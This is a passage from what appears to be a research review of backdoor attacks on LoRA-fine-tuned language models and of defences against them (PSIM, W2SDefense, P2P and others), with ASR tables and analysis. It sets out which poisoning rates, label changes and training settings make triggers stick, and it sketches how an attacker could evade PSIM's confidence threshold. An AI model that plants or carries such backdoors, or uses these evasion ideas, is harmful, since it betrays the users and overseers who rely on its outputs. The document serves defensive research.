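The plots of the models' features are more useful evidence. Poisoned examples formed extra clusters after full fine-tuning but not after ordinary LoRA, and the clusters reappeared under the weak-to-strong attack. The plots support the claim that LoRA failed to learn the trigger in these experiments, but they do not show that compression was the reason.

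### Does LoRA really resist planting?

The case for the weak-to-strong attack depends on ordinary LoRA being a poor way to plant a backdoor, but Zhao's results conflict on whether it is. The table gives the ASR for BadNet on SST-2 with ordinary LoRA and no teacher. The first four rows come from the weak-to-strong paper and the last two from *P2P*, the 2025 defence paper.

| Model | Where the figure appears | ASR |
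|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Main comparison | 15.51% |
| OPT-1.3B | Test with GPT-2 as the teacher | 54.57% |
| LLaMA-8B | Main comparison | 64.58% |
| LLaMA-8B | Test with a teacher poisoned on IMDB | 9.46% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Attack before defence | 100% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Attack before defence | 99.78% |

The two OPT figures probably differ because of the number of poisoned examples. The paper lists 1,000 for its main BadNet experiment on SST-2, and 54.57% is exactly the result it gives elsewhere for 1,500. If so, using 50% more poisoned examples more than tripled the ASR, and the teacher's benefit looks larger against the 15.51% baseline than it would against the baseline for 1,500 examples. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the attack reached 89.77%, 35 points above the 54.57% baseline.

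The LLaMA figures are harder to explain. The baselines have no teacher, so changing the teacher should not affect them. The OPT, Vicuna and Mistral baselines are the same in both tables, but LLaMA's differs for all four attacks. Zhao and colleagues do not comment on the difference. They may have used a different version of the model or different training settings, but either way a single LoRA baseline is weak evidence for a claim about LoRA in general.

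The *P2P* results conflict most directly with the claim that LoRA makes backdoors harder to plant. The attacker poisoned 2% of the training data, or about 138 examples if the team used the same SST-2 training set. InSent, which the paper calls AddSent, reached an ASR of 100% on both models, and ProAttack reached 100% on Qwen and 99.89% on LLaMA. SynAttack, at a 5% poisoning rate, reached 94.30% and 99.78%. On AG's News, the ASR was also above 92% for every attack.

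The experiments differ in several ways that could account for the gap:

- **Labels.** The weak-to-strong paper's main experiments keep every label correct. *P2P* describes the attacker as choosing examples at random and "ensuring their alignment with the target label", which may mean changing labels. It does not say so clearly.
- **Output format.** In *P2P*, the model answers a prompt with a token such as a number or the word "negative". The weak-to-strong paper describes its students as classification models that give each label a score.
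- **Training.** *P2P* used twice the LoRA rank and a learning rate ten times as high. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

Changed labels would make the trigger easier to learn, but they probably don't explain the whole difference, since LoRA's ASR with changed labels was only 60.84% on OPT. The learning rate is a strong candidate for the rest. The weak-to-strong paper gives one learning rate and does not mention a separate one for LoRA, so LoRA may have changed the model too little for it to learn the trigger. In the PSIM experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the learning rate was the only setting that noticeably affected the ASR. Varying the learning rate while holding the labels, model and output format fixed would settle the question, but neither the weak-to-strong paper nor *P2P* does this.

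Independent experiments also found some resistance. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) poisoned BERT-large's training data with a trigger and changed labels, repeating each experiment five times. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30% on SST-2 and on a duplicate-question test. The two methods were about equally resistant on CoLA. A low learning rate can't explain LoRA's advantage, because the team gave low-rank LoRA a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank weakened the resistance, as in Zhao's experiment on OPT.

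Liang and colleagues argue that this happens because a low-rank update leaves training fewer directions in which to separate triggered examples from clean ones. Their proofs assume infinitely wide networks, so the experiments are the better evidence. They also found that LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when they flipped labels at random, without a trigger. Choosing a very low rank to resist backdoors could therefore make a model more vulnerable to mislabeled data.

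BERT-large is far smaller than the models most people now fine-tune, and the results on 8-billion-parameter models give little reason to rely on LoRA for protection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in the LoRA adapters that users share.

This also weakens the case for the weak-to-strong attack. The attacker already controls the training, so they could raise LoRA's rank or learning rate, or change the labels, instead of using a teacher. A fair test would compare the attack with ordinary LoRA at the settings used in *P2P*. Ordinary LoRA already reaches an ASR near 100% at those settings, so a teacher would add almost nothing, except perhaps when the attacker can poison only a few dozen examples.

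## How well do Zhao's defences work, and what do they require?

In tests by Zhao and co-authors, PSIM, W2SDefense and P2P cut the success rate of most attacks from near 100% to below 20%. But PSIM and W2SDefense failed badly in some tests, where about half of the triggered inputs still got the target label.

PSIM and W2SDefense start from a model that may already contain a backdoor and need clean labelled data for the user's task. P2P starts from training data that may be poisoned and adds a fixed prompt to every input the finished model receives.

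### PSIM

PSIM, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module, makes use of the fact that backdoors tend to survive parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The defender copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on clean examples with randomly reassigned labels. If there are two equally likely labels and the copy gives "positive" a probability of p, its average loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. The copy therefore becomes unsure about ordinary reviews. None of the examples contains the trigger, so the copy usually stays confident when the trigger appears.

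Each new input goes to the copy first. If the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set at 0.7 or 0.75, the system rejects the input. Otherwise the working model, which the user has fine-tuned on the correct labels, classifies it. The working model keeps its backdoor, so the defence depends on the copy detecting the trigger.

The table gives results for working models fine-tuned with LoRA, where the attacker knew the task but not the dataset.

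| Model, attack and dataset | ASR without PSIM | ASR with PSIM | CA without PSIM | CA with PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, BadNet, SST-2 | 100% | 0% | 95.94% | 94.78% |
| RoBERTa, SynAttack, SST-2 | 71.10% | 7.40% | 95.79% | 95.13% |
| BERT, InSent, SST-2 | 100% | 17.82% | 92.49% | 86.34% |
| LLaMA, SynAttack, CR | 97.30% | 59.46% | 93.29% | 93.03% |

In the BERT case, about one triggered input in six still succeeds, and the system loses about six correct answers per hundred clean inputs. That loss matters a lot if attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs contained the trigger, PSIM would catch about 82 of them and reject at least 6,000 clean inputs. An operator who sent all the rejected inputs to a human reviewer would find that only about 1% were attacks.

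PSIM still did much better in this case than ONION or back-translation, which both left the ASR at 93.50%. It did worse than SCPD in the LLaMA case, where SCPD lowered the ASR to 41.99% but also lowered clean accuracy to 80.77%.

SynAttack may be harder to catch because its trigger is a grammatical structure that also occurs in ordinary text. Some of the randomly labelled examples would then contain the trigger, so training on them would make the copy less confident about it. But this doesn't explain why PSIM did much better on CR when the attacker knew the dataset, with an ASR of 12.27% instead of 59.46%.

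Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they set the threshold by hand. A defender with no triggered examples can measure how many clean inputs a threshold rejects, but not how many attacks it misses. The paper also reports that very high thresholds reduce clean accuracy. The algorithm implies the opposite, because a higher threshold rejects fewer inputs.

How well PSIM works also depends on how the defender trains the copy. Against BadNet on BERT, the remaining ASR was 7.92% with P-tuning v1, the method used in the main experiments, and 27.79% with P-tuning v2. Full-parameter fine-tuning left the lowest ASR, 3.63%, so PSIM does not strictly need PEFT, though clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with P-tuning v1.

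### W2SDefense

W2SDefense, which appeared in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025, reverses the weak-to-strong attack. A small clean teacher guides a large poisoned student. The defender downloads BERT from its official source, fine-tunes all of its parameters on clean data, and then trains the student on the same data with LoRA. As in the attack, the loss combines cross-entropy, output matching and feature matching. Here the output-matching term is

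T² Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student),

where the sum runs over the labels and T, set to 2, softens both models' probabilities so that the less likely labels count for more.

| Model, attack and task | ASR after LoRA on clean data | ASR after W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, BadNet, SST-2 | 99.78% | 2.20% |
| Qwen2.5, rare-word trigger, report summaries | 95.62% | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5, ProAttack, SST-2 | 100% | 33.66% |
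| LLaMA3, SynAttack, AG's News | 94.80% | 37.60% |
| Vicuna, SynAttack, AG's News | 95.20% | 46.80% |

In the summarization test, the model summarized Chinese radiology reports, and the attacker's target output was the phrase "no special concern needed". For this task, the teacher was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student. On mathematical word problems, where the attacker's target answer was 0, W2SDefense reduced the attack success rate to 3.10%. Both tests used a single model and a rare-word trigger, so they are weaker evidence than the classification results.

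Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Vicuna result is poor because unlearning is harder with more than two classes. That can't be the whole reason, since W2SDefense reduced BadNet's ASR on the same model and dataset to 9.33%.

It is not obvious why the method works at all. The student trains only on clean inputs, so it never sees how the clean teacher responds to the trigger. The ablation, with InSent on SST-2, gives a clue:

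| Loss used to train the student | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Cross-entropy and output matching | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Cross-entropy and feature matching | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
| All three | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

Feature matching accounts for most of the defence's effect, and without output matching it beats the full method on two of the three models. In the attack, by contrast, feature matching did nothing without output matching. A likely reason is that the poisoned student already gives nearly the right outputs on clean inputs, so matching the teacher's outputs changes it little. Its internal features are very different from BERT's, so forcing them to match changes the student a lot and probably also breaks the link between trigger and target label.

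The method also trains more parameters than the term "parameter-efficient" suggests. Zhao and colleagues used a LoRA rank of 512, which for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix means training a quarter as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The high rank alone does not explain the method's success, since ordinary LoRA failed to remove the backdoor even at high ranks.

The paper's own explanation is the information-bottleneck argument. It states, without a derivation, that

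I(Z; Y) under W2SDefense ≥ I(Z; Y) under ordinary PEFT,

where Z is the student's features and Y is the output. The weak-to-strong attack paper uses the same form of inequality to explain why a student learns a backdoor better. Both inequalities could hold, because Y comes from poisoned data in the attack and clean data in the defence. But features that contain more information about the correct label need not contain less about the trigger.

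To explain unlearning, the theory would need another variable, B, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The attack should then raise I(Z; B | Y), the information that the features carry about the trigger beyond what the correct label gives, and the defence should lower it. Researchers would have to measure this quantity on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. In the paper's plots, the extra cluster of poisoned examples disappears after W2SDefense, which is consistent with a decrease in I(Z; B | Y), but the plots do not measure it.

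Two of the paper's smaller tables probably contain copying errors. In the table comparing Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those given elsewhere for LLaMA3. In the other, the ProAttack baselines for LLaMA3 and Vicuna are identical to the BadNet ones, in both accuracy and ASR. The main results don't depend on either table.

A more practical objection is that the user may not need to repair the model. Anyone who can download a clean BERT can usually also download a clean LLaMA3 and fine-tune it on the same clean data. On SST-2, that gives a clean accuracy of 95.94%, compared with 95.83% for the poisoned model after W2SDefense. Repair makes sense only if the third-party model has a valuable ability that the official one lacks, and the experiments do not test whether W2SDefense preserves such an ability.

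### P2P

P2P, short for Poison-to-Poison, plants a second, harmless backdoor while the defender fine-tunes a model on data that may be poisoned. For the film-review classifier, it works as follows:

1. The defender sets aside some training examples, adds a known prompt to each and gives them new labels. "Negative" (0) becomes 2 and "positive" (1) becomes 3.
2. The defender trains the model on the original data together with these altered examples.
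3. In use, the system adds the same prompt to every input, accepts only 2 or 3 as an answer, and translates it back.

The attacker's trigger points to label 0, which is no longer an available answer. For tasks with open-ended answers, the defender puts a fixed prefix before the correct answer instead of changing a label. This extends PDB, an earlier defence that worked only for classification.

In an unusually good result, P2P reduced ProAttack's ASR from 100% to 0.33% on Qwen-3 with SST-2, while clean accuracy rose slightly. When the model answered with words instead of numbers, the ASR was 12.17%. CbaAttack, which spreads several triggers over different parts of the prompt, still had an ASR of 13.82% on Qwen-3. Its ASR on LLaMA-3.1 with CR was 19.73%, the worst text result. Some of the remaining ASR is ordinary error, because a clean model that mislabels 7% or 8% of reviews will sometimes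 give the target label by mistake.

P2P did better on longer answers. In the radiology summaries, the ASR fell from 95.60% to 0.2% for Qwen-3 and from 91.40% to 1.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Summary quality stayed about the same for Qwen-3, but two measures of word overlap with the reference summaries fell by about two points for DeepSeek-R1. On mathematical word problems, the ASR was at most 0.8% for every attack tested, and accuracy usually fell by one to three points. P2P was less effective on memes that combine images and text, where an attack using a fixed trigger sentence succeeded 19.38% of the time.

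The theoretical argument in *P2P* is weaker than the results. Let α be the probability that a triggered input gets one of the new labels, ε the probability that this label is the new version of the target, and β the probability of the target if the model uses an old label. Then

ASR = αε + (1 − α)β.

Training with the prompt should push α towards 1, which leaves ASR = ε. The proof then assumes that ε is "ideally" close to 0, which is what it needed to show. A model could learn that the attacker's trigger means 2 instead of 0, and the attack would still work.

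This could happen if the defender takes the set-aside examples from the poisoned dataset itself. Some would contain the attacker's trigger, and relabelling them would tie the trigger to the new version of the target label. The paper is unclear about where the examples come from. It describes them as a subset of the suspect dataset, but also as data that the defender generates with a language model or collects online.

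If the examples P2P alters must be clean, it needs a lot of clean data, since the experiments altered 20% to 30% of the training set. Zhao and colleagues also tried training on only the clean part, and accuracy on AG's News fell by 8.5 points, so the suspect data is worth keeping at least for that task.

### What each defence asks of the defender

| | PSIM | W2SDefense | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may be poisoned | The model | The model | The training data |
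| Clean labelled data | Yes | Yes | Possibly, for the set-aside examples |
| Separate clean model | No | Yes, a small teacher | No, but the starting model must be clean |
| Access to model weights | Yes | Yes | Enough to fine-tune |
| Change when the model is in use | A second model checks every input | None | A fixed prompt on every input |
| Tasks tested | Text classification | Classification, summaries, mathematics | The same, plus image-and-text classification |
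| Test against an attacker who knows the defence | No | No | No |

None of the three defences requires the defender to know the trigger or the target label, which is an advantage because defenders rarely know either.

Among Zhao's defences, only PSIM and W2SDefense have been compared directly, using the BadNet attack on SST-2. W2SDefense left a lower attack success rate on LLaMA3 (2.20%, versus 15.18% for PSIM) and, by a small margin, on Vicuna. PSIM did better on Qwen2.5 (0.66%, versus 7.04% for W2SDefense).

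The need for clean data limits who can use these methods. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that cleans models for its customers. The paper lists W2SDefense among the defences that need clean data from the customer's task, which the customer may be unable or unwilling to share. Its alternative, ProtoPurify, trains pairs of clean and backdoored models in advance and subtracts one set of weights from the other to find changes that many backdoors share. It then suppresses similar changes in the customer's model. Chen, Sun and colleagues report that ProtoPurify reduced the ASR to below 10% and remained effective in tests against attackers who know about the defence.

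The lack of tests against attackers who know how the defence works is probably the most serious gap in the evidence for Zhao's defences. PSIM, for example, relies on the backdoor making the model very confident. An attacker who knew this could try to train a backdoor that favours the target label only moderately, which would still change the answer but might stay below PSIM's confidence threshold.

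### Evidence from rival defences

The results above for PSIM, W2SDefense and P2P all come from papers that Zhao co-wrote. Two 2026 studies by other groups compare several defences, but their main comparisons leave out all three. The studies still suggest where Zhao's results might not carry over.

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against attacks that changed the labels and attacks that kept them correct. The table gives average ASRs over three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

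| Defence | ASR, changed labels | ASR, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | about 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They compared a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. Let g be the target label's score minus the correct label's score. The part of the backdoor's effect that needs both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

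(g_poisoned, trigger − g_poisoned, no trigger) − (g_clean, trigger − g_clean, no trigger).

For three attacks with changed labels, this accounted for at least 86.6% of the total shift towards the target.

They then sorted the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the poisoned examples had changed labels, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the trigger was in a poisoned model's input. When the labels were correct, only 10 to 16 were, and 23 to 26 also contributed to the model's normal behaviour. This makes sense because a clean-label trigger appears alongside ordinary evidence for the same label. A defence that works by removing a separate backdoor mechanism will therefore have little to remove after a clean-label attack.

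When Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious features to their values in a clean fine-tuned model, the ASR fell to 15.4% or less for both kinds of attack. This is good evidence that the features matter, but it does not directly show why BEEAR or RepGuard fails. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the team reported results for the settings that gave the lowest ASR without much loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not choose settings that way.

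Zhao and colleagues tested both PSIM and W2SDefense on clean-label attacks, and good results on those do not show that either defence would stop an attack that changes labels. PSIM might even do better against such an attack, since a model usually learns the trigger more strongly when labels are changed, but this would need testing.

The other study, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), examines backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Unlike the backdoors in Zhao's summary and mathematics tests, these have no single target answer. The average ASR was 65.18% with no defence and ranged from 22.61% to 52.27% with seven existing defences. The team's own method, DeCNIP, searches for strings that act like triggers and weakens the roughly 0.1% of neurons that respond to them. It reduced the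 average ASR to 2.90%.

The results also varied widely between models. After fine-tuning on safety examples, the attack success rate was 1.22% on Qwen2.5 but 54.06% on Llama 2. W2SDefense's summarization and mathematics results come from Qwen2.5 alone.
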